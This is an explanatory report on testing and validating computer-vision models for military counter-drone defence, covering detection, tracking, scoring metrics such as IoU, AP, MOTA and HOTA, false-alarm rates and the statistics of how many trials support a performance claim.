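# Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Computer Vision for Military Counter-Drone Defence

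## What the vision models do and why they are tested before deployment

Counter-drone systems, which armed forces often call C-UAS (counter-uncrewed aircraft systems), combine sensors, software and countermeasures to find and stop hostile drones. Many carry visible-light (electro-optical) cameras or infrared (thermal) cameras, which make warm objects stand out. A computer-vision model, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, processes the pictures. It may find a drone in the frame, tell it from a bird or an aeroplane, follow it, and give an interceptor the position to steer towards in the last seconds of an interception. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out how well a model does these jobs, ideally before anyone relies on it.

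### One engagement, step by step

When a small quadcopter approaches an ammunition depot, a radar might detect an object at two kilometres and send its bearing to a motorised mount, which turns a camera towards it. The first vision model, the detector, receives single video frames. Each frame from a full-HD colour camera is a grid of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel. The detector returns a list of rectangles around possible drones, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software discards the rectangles that score below a threshold and sends the rest to an operator's screen and to the tracking software. People choose the threshold, and lowering it catches more faint drones but also causes more false detections of birds such as gulls.

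Classification identifies the kind of object inside the rectangle. The classifier takes the pixels in the rectangle and returns a score for each entry in a fixed list, such as drone, bird, aeroplane and helicopter. Many detectors locate and classify objects in one pass. Some models also separate quadcopters from fixed-wing drones, or look for a payload. A person or the command software then decides whether to treat the object as a threat. The label does not show who owns the drone. Both sides in a war may fly the same commercial quadcopter, so evidence that a drone is hostile has to come from flight plans, radio signals or a message from the neighbouring unit.

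The tracker receives successive frames and a starting rectangle around an object. For each new frame, it outputs a rectangle for the same object, an identity number that should stay with that object, and ideally a flag when the object has gone out of sight. The survey *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as continuously locking onto the target's location and predicting its path. The camera mount uses the tracker's output to stay pointed at the target, and the operator uses it to decide whether to engage.

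If the operator launches an interceptor drone, terminal guidance begins once the interceptor's own sensor takes over. The onboard model receives frames from a small, shaking camera closing fast on the target and returns the target's position in the image, which the flight controller acts on directly. Depending on the system, a person may still watch the video and be able to call off the attack, but nobody has time to check each frame. The object that the interceptor's camera finds at handover must also be the one the ground crew approved.

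An error at any step passes to the next. If each of the four steps succeeded 95% of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would succeed about 81% of the time. But the failures are related, because a blurred speck that is hard to detect is also likely to be hard to classify and track. Good scores for the separate models are therefore not enough to work out how often the whole chain will succeed in an engagement.

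### Cameras among the other sensors

Cameras seldom work alone in this role. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), which also sets out a standard method for field trials, collected data on 260 counter-drone systems and analysed the 144 with enough detail. Radio-frequency monitoring was the most common sensor, found in 64% of them, followed by radar in 55%, visible-light cameras in 47% and thermal cameras in 35%. Acoustic sensors were in 10%. The shares overlap because some systems combined sensors; 23% used four or more technologies, while 53% relied on one, mostly radio monitoring or radar. These figures count products and don't measure how well they work, and the project behind them served civil security more than armies.

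A camera can partly fill the gaps left by other sensors. Radio monitoring cannot detect a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting. Radar works in the dark and measures range, but small drones reflect little of its signal, and their signatures resemble those of birds. A camera produces an image that a person can interpret, and it emits nothing that could reveal its position. The review found that visible-light cameras very often serve as secondary sensors, helping to identify what another sensor has detected or giving the operator a visual cue.

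A model that performs well on frames with a drone near the centre may do much worse when the radar's bearing is two degrees off and the drone sits at the edge of the frame or outside it. In its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) therefore requires testers to examine the model together with the other components and the people who use it.

### Twelve pixels

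The arithmetic of a camera explains much of the difficulty. Suppose that the lens covers a field of view 10 degrees wide and the sensor has 1,920 pixels across. Ten degrees is 0.1745 radians, so each pixel covers about 0.000091 radians. For a small object the angle it fills is close to its width divided by its distance:

pixels across the target ≈ (width ÷ distance) ÷ (field of view in radians ÷ pixels across the sensor)

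A drone 0.5 m wide at 450 m spans 0.00111 radians, or about 12 pixels. At 1,000 m it spans 5 to 6 pixels. On a thermal camera with 640 pixels across the same field of view, it spans a third as many pixels at each distance. The last column of the table assumes the drone flies straight at the camera at 30 metres per second.

| Distance | Width in visible-light image (1,920 pixels across) | Width in thermal image (640 pixels across) | Time until arrival |
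|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 37 pixels | 12 pixels | 5 s |
| 450 m | 12 pixels | 4 pixels | 15 s |
| 1,000 m | 5.5 pixels | 1.8 pixels | 33 s |

Real recordings contain targets this small. Ding and colleagues describe a collection filmed from other drones in which the targets range from 136 by 75 pixels down to 6 by 3, and the smallest was only 150 m away. A narrower lens would put more pixels on the drone but cover less sky. Even at 10 degrees per camera, it takes 36 cameras to cover the horizon once, and a single camera on a mount has to be pointed in the right direction first.

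A drone twelve pixels wide in the image shows little detail of its rotors or payload. It may also be hard to distinguish from a bird, because a single camera measures angles and cannot tell a small, near object from a large, distant one. A bird with a one-metre wingspan at 900 m appears as wide as the half-metre drone at 450 m. Motion over several frames helps, since a bird flaps and a quadcopter can hover, but a gliding gull and a fixed-wing drone move in similar ways.

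A drone that stands out as a dark speck against a clear sky may vanish against a treeline or a row of roofs. Ding and colleagues point out that heat from hillsides and buildings also creates clutter in thermal images. Darkness, haze, fog and rain degrade visible-light images. Thermal cameras cope with darkness, but heavy rain, dense fog and hot weather reduce the contrast they depend on.

The operator also cannot delay the decision to get a better picture. The drone in the table doubles its width in the image between 1,000 m and 450 m, but waiting for that larger image takes 18 of the 33 seconds available.

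### What the four words mean

People in the field use the four terms in TEVV loosely, often as synonyms. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how they relate. Evaluation, the broadest term, means determining by a documented method whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one of several methods of evaluation, and it measures a defined characteristic by a specified and repeatable procedure.

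For example, an army might order a detector that must find a half-metre quadcopter by the time it is 450 m away, in daylight, on at least 95% of approaches.

- **Testing:** Engineers run the detector on 200 recorded approaches and log that it found the drone in time on 194 of them.
- **Evaluation:** A team judges those results along with the false alarms, the conditions of the six misses and interviews with operators.
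- **Verification:** The team compares the findings with the order. At 97% in the sample the detector meets the stated figure, statistical doubts aside.
- **Validation:** The team asks whether the detector serves the unit guarding the depot. At 30 metres per second a detection at 450 m leaves 15 seconds, and if the crew needs 20 to identify the object and respond, the detector fails.

The same product can thus pass verification and fail validation. Improving the model's accuracy at 450 m would not help, because the fault lies in the requirement. According to NIST's outline, validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, which a developer may not have.

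The word "validation" regularly causes confusion because it has a second meaning in machine learning, where a "validation dataset" is a set of images that developers use to tune a model while they build it. Good results on this dataset do not count as validation in the TEVV sense. DoD separates it from the training data, a test dataset that developers and testers share, and an independent test dataset that developers never receive.

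The definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are not settled. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for assembling custom assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments on its definitions of all four terms until October 6.

### The conditions behind a result

Any test result holds only for certain conditions, and the operational design domain specifies the conditions in which a system should work. For the depot, it might cover multirotor and fixed-wing drones between 0.3 and 3 m across, at 100 to 800 m, in daylight and light rain, over fields and forest edge, seen through a specific camera and lens. Testers use the domain to decide what to sample, and commanders use it to decide when to stop relying on the model.

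Domain shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. A model trained on images of quadcopters over summer fields will encounter it when snow falls, when the army changes the camera lens, or when the enemy repaints its drones. Shift can also occur inside the operational design domain, for example if the domain statement includes light rain but the training images contain none. The independent test dataset in the DoD manual is meant to expose domain shift, so it includes examples that differ from the training data as well as examples that resemble it.

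No team can test every combination of target, range, weather and background. In slides on the Pentagon's guidebook for developmental testing of AI, CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, says that evaluation will have to expand beyond the tested conditions to describe the system's capabilities, limitations and risks. This is harder than reporting a score because the evaluator must make claims about untested cases.

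### What the errors cost

In January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, and killed American troops. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported preliminary findings that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone. If so, they detected the drone but failed to identify it correctly.

A single false alarm caused by a bird does little harm, but repeated ones are a problem because each takes an operator's attention, and an interceptor chasing a gull is unavailable for the next drone. In *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*, Anaudov, Chua and colleagues propose an assurance framework for counter-drone vision and identify the human capacity to vet a model's outputs as the new bottleneck. After many false alarms, a crew may also raise the alarm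 threshold or stop watching the screen, and then miss real drones.

Engaging a friendly or civilian aircraft is the error with the longest public record. Sprenger's *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024) reports that a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two missiles at an American MQ-9, a large surveillance and strike drone, and that both missed. In September 2025, soldiers at the Borris range in Denmark fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) relays evidence from the broadcaster TV2 that the target may have been a passenger plane, which contradicts the Danish defence command's account.

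In *«Вогонь по своїх»* ("Fire on one's own"), the outlet Новини Донбасу relays an account by the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov. A Ukrainian crew launched a Switchblade 600 attack drone, which lost its control link to Ukrainian jamming, flew back to a fallback point and circled near Ukrainian positions. The monitoring system marked it as hostile, and interceptor drones destroyed it. Beskrestnov adds that pilots have seconds to identify a target while commanders demand an immediate result. Nobody knows how often this kind of friendly fire happens. UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони*, citing Business Insider, reports that soldiers sometimes shoot down any drone they see to be on the safe side. It also quotes a manufacturer who counts friendly fire and friendly jamming among the main causes of equipment losses at the front.

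None of the errors in these accounts is attributed to a vision model. The accounts are evidence of the consequences of such errors, but not of how often a camera-based system would make them. The Switchblade case suggests a limit to what better vision could achieve, because a classifier that correctly labelled the object "drone" would not have saved it.

The remaining error occurs during tracking and terminal guidance. Drones turn abruptly, which changes their apparent size and shape, so a tracker can lose its target. If another drone, a bird or a bright patch of roof is nearby, the lock may move to that object without any alarm. An interceptor that follows the new lock will at best miss and at worst strike something nobody chose to attack. The person who approved the engagement did so from an earlier, correct picture, whereas in the other errors that person at least had the wrong object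 in view when deciding.

### Why the estimates have to come first

A commander who puts such a model into service accepts some rate of each error, whether or not anybody has measured it. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain what measurement changes, using a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A decision-maker knows the consequences of every option under certainty, the possible outcomes and their probabilities under risk, and only the possible outcomes under uncertainty. A camera that watches open sky cannot provide certainty. Burton and Herd see the task of safety assurance as turning decisions under uncertainty into decisions under risk.

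A simple model shows what is gained. Let *p* be the probability that a tracked object is a hostile drone, *M* the cost of leaving a hostile drone alone, and *F* the cost of shooting down something harmless. If every shot hits and the shot itself is free, holding fire has an expected cost of *pM* and engaging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Engaging is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

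With *F* four times as large as *M*, *p* has to exceed 0.8. The law of war does not reduce to this inequality, and few people would put a number on the loss of an airliner. But every version of the reasoning requires *p*, and the model's confidence score does not provide it. Suppose the classifier gives an object in fog a score of 0.9, but only six in ten objects with that score in fog are drones. Then *p* is at most 0.6, and lower if some of those drones are friendly, so the rule favours holding fire. An operator who reads 0.9 as a probability would shoot. Only tests in fog, against known correct answers, could have revealed the difference, and the operator cannot run them in the 15 seconds available.

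Error rates also have to be measured before deployment because they determine where to set the threshold, whether a second sensor must confirm a detection, and how much authority to leave with the software. Operators can correct those choices once the system is in service, but only after errors have occurred, and operational records undercount the errors because a drone that no sensor noticed and that did no damage does not appear in any log.

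Testing cannot turn all uncertainty into risk. Knight's categories depend on someone being able to list the possible outcomes, and an adversary may arrive with an airframe nobody listed. Burton and Herd treat such cases as a deeper kind of ignorance, which a system cannot manage by itself because the relevant knowledge does not exist yet. They also note that the evidence itself may be uncertain. For example, a failure rate from 200 recorded approaches is only as reliable as the choice of recordings. They recommend combining measured results with explicit reasoning about what the measurements leave out, and continuing to revise both after the system enters service.

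## The measures and the statistics behind a performance claim

A manufacturer who calls a drone detector "97% accurate" may mean that the model found the drone in 97% of video frames, or that 97% of its detections were drones. A crew cannot work out from either figure how many false alarms to expect in a night, and either figure may be based on only a few flights.

### Hits, misses and false detections

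Testers score a detector by comparing its rectangles with the ground truth, which for recorded video usually means boxes that people have drawn around each drone. A predicted box that matches a true one is a true positive (TP). A predicted box without a partner is a false positive (FP), and a true box without a partner is a false negative (FN), or miss. Two ratios follow:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

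recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

If a video contains 100 drone appearances and the detector draws 90 boxes, 81 of them on drones, its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.81. Some studies instead report the false negative rate (1 − recall) and the false discovery rate (1 − precision), as Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) do in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection*. None of these formulas includes true negatives, because nobody can count the patches of sky where a detector rightly drew nothing. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, therefore has no natural definition for a detector, and a buyer who is quoted an "accuracy" figure has to ask which ratio the seller means.

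To decide whether two boxes match, testers compute their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A detection counts as a hit if its IoU reaches a threshold. According to *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023), the threshold of 0.5 used in the Pascal VOC object-detection competition was the gold standard for several years.

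### Why overlap is harsh on small drones

Suppose the true box is 8 by 8 pixels and the detector draws a same-sized box two pixels too far right and two too low. The boxes share 6 × 6 = 36 pixels and together cover 64 + 64 − 36 = 92, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.39. At a threshold of 0.5, the tester records a false detection and a missed drone. If the drone is half a metre wide, two pixels amount to 12.5 cm, which makes no difference to an operator looking at the screen. With an 80-by-80 box, the same displacement leaves 6,084 shared pixels out of 6,716, an IoU of 0.91.

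The annotated boxes used as ground truth can be off by a few pixels. Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020), in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, inspected 100 thermal videos from the Anti-UAV Challenge, a drone-tracking competition, and corrected the boxes by matching the drone's image from one frame to the next. A human judge preferred the corrected boxes in 66 of the videos. In those 66, the differences between the old and new box centres had a standard deviation of 2.7 pixels horizontally and 1.7 vertically.

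Those errors did little harm because the drones were fairly large. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Visual Detection and Tracking using Deep Neural Networks* (Isaac-Medina, Organisciak and colleagues, 2021) gives the average size of a thermal drone in an Anti-UAV collection as 52 by 29 pixels. Shifting a box of that size by 2.7 and 1.7 pixels leaves an IoU of about 0.81. The same shift on an 8-by-8 box leaves 0.35, so a detector that placed its box perfectly would fail a threshold of 0.5.

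For this reason, some drone studies also score at a threshold of 0.25. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which tests detectors on computer-generated weather, uses it explicitly to allow for uncertain labels. An 8-pixel box may be off by just under 1.5 pixels both horizontally and vertically at 0.5, and by about 2.9 at 0.25. The 0.25 threshold seems reasonable for a detector that only has to draw an operator's attention to the right patch of sky, but it is too loose for steering an interceptor. For that task, testers would do better to report the distance between the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes, in pixels or as an angle.

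Scores at different IoU thresholds are not comparable. On the Drone-vs-Bird videos, where the average drone measured 34 by 23 pixels, Isaac-Medina and colleagues obtained a best score of 0.667 at a threshold of 0.5. Their best score averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to a stricter 0.95 was 0.283, from a different detector. The older 0.5 threshold is still in use alongside 0.25. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) reports its results at 0.5 on videos from the same competition.

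Other scoring choices can change the result as much. Koksal and colleagues count a detection as a false alarm only when it does not touch the true box, so a loose box counts as a miss but not as a false alarm. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) reports a second set of scores that includes only objects larger than 16 by 16 pixels. Excluding the smaller objects cut one detector's share of false detections on one set of recordings from 25.8% to 6.7%. The half-metre quadcopter that was 12 pixels wide at 450 m would be too small to count in the 6.7% figure.

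### Average precision

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold that people choose for the detector. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by covering every threshold at once. The tester ranks all detections by confidence, works down the list, and plots precision against recall after each one. AP is the area under the resulting curve, as *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Quadrotor UAV Detection and Tracking Methods* (2024) defines it. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over the classes:

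mAP = (AP of class 1 + … + AP of class *C*) ÷ *C*

If "drone" is the only class, average precision (AP) and mean average precision (mAP) are the same. The number in a label such as mAP@0.5 is the IoU threshold, and mAP@0.5–0.95 is an average over ten thresholds in steps of 0.05.

A test set contains four drones. The detector returns five boxes: two drones with scores of 0.95 and 0.90, a gull with 0.70, a third drone with 0.60 and a cloud with 0.30. It misses the fourth drone. Precision at the three hits is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and each drone accounts for a quarter of the recall axis, so average precision (AP) = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.69. A crew that sets the score threshold at 0.8 has no false detections but misses half the drones. With the same detector and the same AP, a crew that sets it at 0.5 finds three of the four drones, but one in four of its detections is false.

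A detector can have a respectable average precision (AP) and still miss more drones than any unit would accept. Lenhard and colleagues tested one thermal detector that had an mAP@0.25 of 0.747 but missed 53.7% of the drones at their chosen confidence threshold.

AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score would not change the AP, so a high AP does not show that the scores are accurate as probabilities. To check that, testers have to group detections by score and count how many in each group were drones.

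### From frames to an hour on watch

A low rate of false detections per frame can still interrupt an operator often. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so a detector that makes a false detection in 0.1% of them makes 90 an hour. If every false detection reaches the operator, that is one interruption every 40 seconds on average.

Results from real footage can be of the same order. Koksal and colleagues report 2.2 false alarms per minute, or 132 an hour, for a detector that found the drone in 97.1% of cases. Their videos ran at 30 frames a second, so only about one frame in 800 contained a false alarm.

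A false discovery rate measured on a benchmark does not show this load, because the rate depends on how often drones appear. A detector might have 97% recall and make a false detection in 0.1% of frames. On a benchmark with a drone in every frame, about 0.1% of its detections are false. At a depot where drones are in view for one minute a day, the same detector, running at 25 frames per second, makes 1,455 correct detections in that minute and 2,160 false ones over the 24 hours, so 60% of its detections are false.

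The term "false alarm rate" can refer to different measures. In *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (DTI stands for detection, tracking and identification), Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues (2024) define it as the share of alarms that are false. In this report, it means the number of false alarms per unit of operating time, because a commander needs that figure to plan a watch.

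Software rarely passes single-frame detections straight to the operator. It may first require detections near the same place in three consecutive frames. This filter removes fewer false detections than it would if they occurred independently in each frame. They tend to come in runs, because a gull that resembles a drone in one frame still resembles one 40 milliseconds later. With independent errors, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, and the 90 false detections an hour would fall to roughly one alarm in 11,000 hours. If instead three gulls caused the 90 detections, each over 30 consecutive frames, the operator would get three alarms.

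Filtering also delays detection, especially when the drone is hard to see. A detector that finds the drone in 97% of frames needs, on average, just over three frames to get three hits in a row. At 50% it needs 14 frames, or 0.6 seconds. At 30% it needs 51 frames, or about two seconds, in which a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 62 m. These averages again treat frames as independent, and a drone that fades into a treeline for several seconds would take longer to detect. A fair report therefore gives the false alarm rate and the delay with the same filter running, so that a developer can't quote the delay from an unfiltered detector and the false alarms from a filtered one.

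### What a tracking score can hide

The most common score for trackers, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), adds up three kinds of error:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) ÷ true boxes

An identity switch occurs when the number attached to a drone changes from one match to the next. Each switch counts once, however long the mistake lasts. IDF1 works with whole tracks. The tester pairs each predicted track with at most one true track so that as many boxes as possible agree, and then computes

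IDF1 = 2 × IDTP ÷ (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDTP is the number of boxes that agree within the paired tracks, and IDFP and IDFN are the numbers of predicted and true boxes left over. *MOTChallenge* (2020) explains that the aim is to measure how well a tracker preserves identity over the whole sequence.

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, proposed higher order tracking accuracy as a compromise. For a given IoU threshold,

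HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

Detection accuracy (DetA) is TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN). Association accuracy (AssA) is the average score of the correct boxes. Each correct box belongs to a predicted track and a true track, and its score is the number of boxes on which the two tracks agree divided by the number of boxes in either track. The final HOTA is a mean over 19 IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

The table applies the formulas to an invented 40-second video with 1,000 frames and two drones, one approved as a target and one friendly. Every box the tracker draws fits exactly.

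| What goes wrong | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two numbers swap after frame 500 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The two numbers swap after frame 950 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| The tracker misses both drones in every fifth frame | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| The tracker misses both drones for 200 frames in a row | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In this example, MOTA is nearly perfect even though an interceptor would have ended up following the friendly drone. The example is artificial, but real trackers' scores show the same bias towards detection. Luiten and colleagues found that, for the ten best trackers on MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, detection errors weighed on average almost 100 times as much in MOTA as identity switches.

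IDF1 and HOTA drop noticeably for the swap halfway through the video but barely change for the one after frame 950. The later swap happens in the last two seconds, when an interceptor is closest and a person has the least time to intervene, but all three scores give the end of the video no extra weight.

None of the three separates the last two rows. A gap of one frame lasts 40 milliseconds and is easy to bridge, while a gap of 200 frames lasts eight seconds. Luiten and colleagues acknowledge that HOTA leaves out such fragmentation by design, and they offer a variant that includes it. They also offer a version with adjustable weights because different uses call for different priorities. They say that in surveillance, human observers can easily ignore extra detections, but this may be harder for a crew with 15 seconds per drone.

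The Anti-UAV challenges use a different score, state accuracy, which also tests whether a tracker recognises that the drone has left the picture. The formula in *Anti-UAV* (2021) is

SA = (1 ÷ *T*) × Σ [IoUₜ × *v*ₜ + *p*ₜ × (1 − *v*ₜ)]

*T* is the number of frames, *v*ₜ is 1 if the drone is visible in frame *t* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₜ is 1 if the tracker reports that there is no drone. In each frame, the tracker scores its IoU if the drone is visible, or 1 if the drone is out of sight and the tracker reports that there is none. A tracker that never reports a drone would score 0.6 on a video in which the drone is absent from 60% of the frames.

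In the 2023 challenge, the organisers subtracted a penalty from a tracker's score for reporting a visible drone as absent. The penalty was 0.2 × *m*^0.3, where *m* is the share of frames with a visible drone in which the tracker made that mistake (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023, *The 3rd Anti-UAV Workshop & Challenge*). The best team scored 0.700 when the organisers supplied the drone's position in the first frame, and 0.611, on different videos, when the tracker had to find the drone itself.

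The penalty can give a tracker that reports losing the drone a lower score than one that follows the wrong object. Suppose the drone is visible in all 1,000 frames, and the tracker follows it with an IoU of 0.8 for the first 900 and then loses it. If it reports the loss for the last 100 frames, it scores 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. If it locks onto a gull instead, it scores 0.72. For an interceptor, locking onto the gull is worse, because a reported loss at least lets the system break off the engagement.

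Koksal and colleagues noticed a further gap in the 2020 version of the state accuracy formula. It assumes at most one box per frame, so extra false detections do not lower the score. Their version changes the denominator so that each one does. State accuracy remains in use, and *CST Anti-UAV* (2025) and *UAUTrack* (2025) both report it beside "success" and "precision". Success summarises overlap at many thresholds. Precision in single-object tracking differs from a detector's precision and usually means the share of frames in which the box's centre lies within a set distance of the true centre.

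### Quantities for terminal guidance

Once an interceptor steers by its own camera, the tester needs measures tied to the engagement.

Lock retention is the share of engagements in which the tracker stays on the approved target from handover to a stated end point. It must be reported with a duration, because a tracker with a 1% chance of losing its target in any second holds it through 90% of ten-second approaches but only 74% of thirty-second ones. A switch to another object counts as a failure even if the video shows an unbroken lock. The nearest published measures come from Mohamoud and colleagues. Their "track completeness" is the fraction of a drone's time in the area during which any track covers it, and their "longest track segment" is the largest fraction of that time that a single unbroken track covers. A drone followed throughout by four tracks of equal length, one after another,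 would have a completeness of 100% and a longest segment of 25%.

Reacquisition time runs from when the tracker loses the target to when it is correctly tracking it again. If the target passed behind a tree, timing may instead start when the target reappears, so testers have to state which starting point they used. Averages mislead here because they leave out permanent losses. If a tracker recovers from eight losses in 0.4 seconds each and never recovers from two others, its mean reacquisition time is 0.4 seconds, even though the two permanent losses matter most. The share of losses recovered within a stated time, such as half a second, counts all ten losses and here would be 80%.

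Latency is the time between the camera capturing a frame and the flight controller receiving the position computed from it. A target crossing at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in a tenth of a second, six times the width of a half-metre drone. Testers have to measure latency on the hardware that will fly. They also have to record its spread as well as its mean, because a controller can allow for a steady delay more easily than for an occasional long one.

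Miss distance is the smallest separation between interceptor and target during the pass. Unlike the other three quantities, it describes the result of the whole guidance loop, including the airframe and controls, so a large miss distance does not by itself show that the vision model was at fault. Measuring it requires an independent record of both flight paths. A record accurate only to 2 m cannot support a claimed miss distance of half a metre.

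### A chain of four steps

Suppose tests give success rates of 0.95 for detection, 0.90 for classification, 0.90 for tracking up to handover and 0.85 for terminal guidance. If failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.65

Every part works at least 85% of the time, yet a third of the engagements fail.

But the steps are not independent, because some conditions, such as fog, make all of them more likely to fail. In the simulations in *Beyond Clear Skies*, fog raised the share of missed drones by 12.7 percentage points and snow by 15.8, compared with the same scenes in clear weather. The next table uses invented figures to split the same four rates between clear air and fog, with the steps assumed to be independent only within each kind of weather.

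| Step | Clear air (80% of approaches) | Fog (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Classification | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Tracking to handover | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Terminal guidance | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Whole chain | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The shared cause raises the chain's average success rate from 0.65 to 0.73, because the failures fall in the same engagements instead of being spread across many. But a unit that relied on either average would badly overestimate the chain's performance in a foggy week, when it works about one time in seven. An attacker who can choose the weather will attack when conditions like these make the chain less reliable.

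Without any assumption about dependence, the four overall rates only place the chain's success rate between 60%, if no two failures coincide, and 85%, if all the other failures occur in engagements where terminal guidance also fails. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring each step on the previous step's output. If 0.90 is the tracker's success rate on drones that the real detector found and the real classifier labelled correctly, and the terminal-guidance figure comes from real handovers, the product is exact without assuming independence. Many tracking benchmarks instead start the tracker with a perfect box in the first frame, which a deployed tracker seldom gets.

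### How many trials

If a system's true success rate is *p*, the probability that it succeeds in *n* independent trials without a failure is *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.90 and *n* = 29 this is 0.047. A system that works only 90% of the time would therefore pass 29 trials in a row less than once in twenty attempts, and statisticians say that 29 successes support a rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. The general condition is

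*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Success rate to support | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it planned 29 trials, saw one failure and then added 17 more to reach 46, it would give the system a second chance to pass, which the calculation does not account for.

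When failures occur, a confidence interval gives the range of true rates consistent with the result. The detector for the depot found the drone in time on 194 of 200 approaches, or 97%, against a requirement of 95%. The 95% interval runs from 93.6% to 98.9%, so the true rate may be below the requirement. The one-sided test used for the table also gives a lower limit below 95%, at about 94.2%. To meet the requirement under that test, the detector could have failed on at most four of the 200 approaches.

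The same reasoning applies to false alarms, with hours in place of trials. If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate, three hours without one support a claim of less than one an hour at 95% confidence. A claim of less than one a day requires three days without a false alarm, so a clip of a few minutes cannot support either claim.

These calculations also assume that the team tested only one system. If it tested 20 candidate models, each with a true success rate of 85%, any one of them would have less than a 1% chance of passing 29 trials without a failure. But the chance that at least one would do so is about one in six, if their results are independent. A developer who reported only that model's results would make an inadequate model look impressive. Testing the model again on approaches not used to select it would correct this.

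### Frames are not trials

A drone's approach that lasts 40 seconds produces 1,000 frames at 25 frames a second. A detector that finds the drone in every frame has not passed 1,000 independent trials, because the drone, the background, the light and the camera barely change between consecutive frames. If it finds the drone in one frame, it will probably find it in the next.

Koksal and colleagues found similar redundancy in training data. When they dropped every second frame from the training videos, the detector's hit rate was 97.5%, against 97.1% with all the frames. Lenhard and colleagues found thermal footage in which the recording software had copied frames to bring a slow camera's output up to a standard video frame rate. They also found a sequence in which the detector lost a plainly visible drone after the camera adjusted its contrast. Copied frames add no information, and a loss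 like this can last for many frames, so a tester who counts frames would count one failure dozens of times.

A formula from survey sampling shows how much the dependence matters. For *N* frames from recordings of *m* frames each,

effective number of trials = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames in the same recording. Twenty approaches of 1,000 frames each give 20,000 frames, which are equivalent to about 40 independent trials if *ρ* = 0.5 and only about 200 even if *ρ* = 0.1. A recall of 97% over 20,000 independent frames would have a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. With 40 effective trials, the margin is roughly 5 points, which is larger than most of the differences between competing detectors.

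The simplest remedy is to score each approach once, as a success or failure by 450 m, and to count approaches. A tester who wants to keep frame-level measures such as recall or AP can use a bootstrap to get the interval. The tester draws whole approaches at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recomputes the score, and does this a thousand times or more to see how much the score varies.

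Approaches can depend on each other too. Twenty-nine passes by the same quadcopter on one sunny afternoon share the airframe, the light, the wind and the pilot. They may support a claim of a 90% success rate for that drone on a similar afternoon, but they count as only one trial of how the system copes with different weather.

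## What recorded benchmarks show

Few teams can fly drones every time they change a detector, so most published scores come from recordings. Someone films drones, people draw boxes around them, and the organisers divide the videos into training sequences for building models and test sequences for scoring them. Every model is scored in the same way on the same test frames. The method is cheap and repeatable, but its results cover only the drones, places and cameras in the recordings.

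### How a challenge works

The Drone-vs-Bird challenge began in 2017. Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues (2021), in *Drone vs. Bird Detection*, describe the 2020 round, which six of them organised. Teams received 77 videos annotated with bounding boxes and could add training data from elsewhere. A week before the deadline, they received 14 unannotated test videos. They ran their detectors on these and returned predicted boxes, each with a confidence score. The organisers compared the predictions with their own annotations at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and ranked the entries by average precision. Of the 23 teams that requested the data, three submitted valid results.

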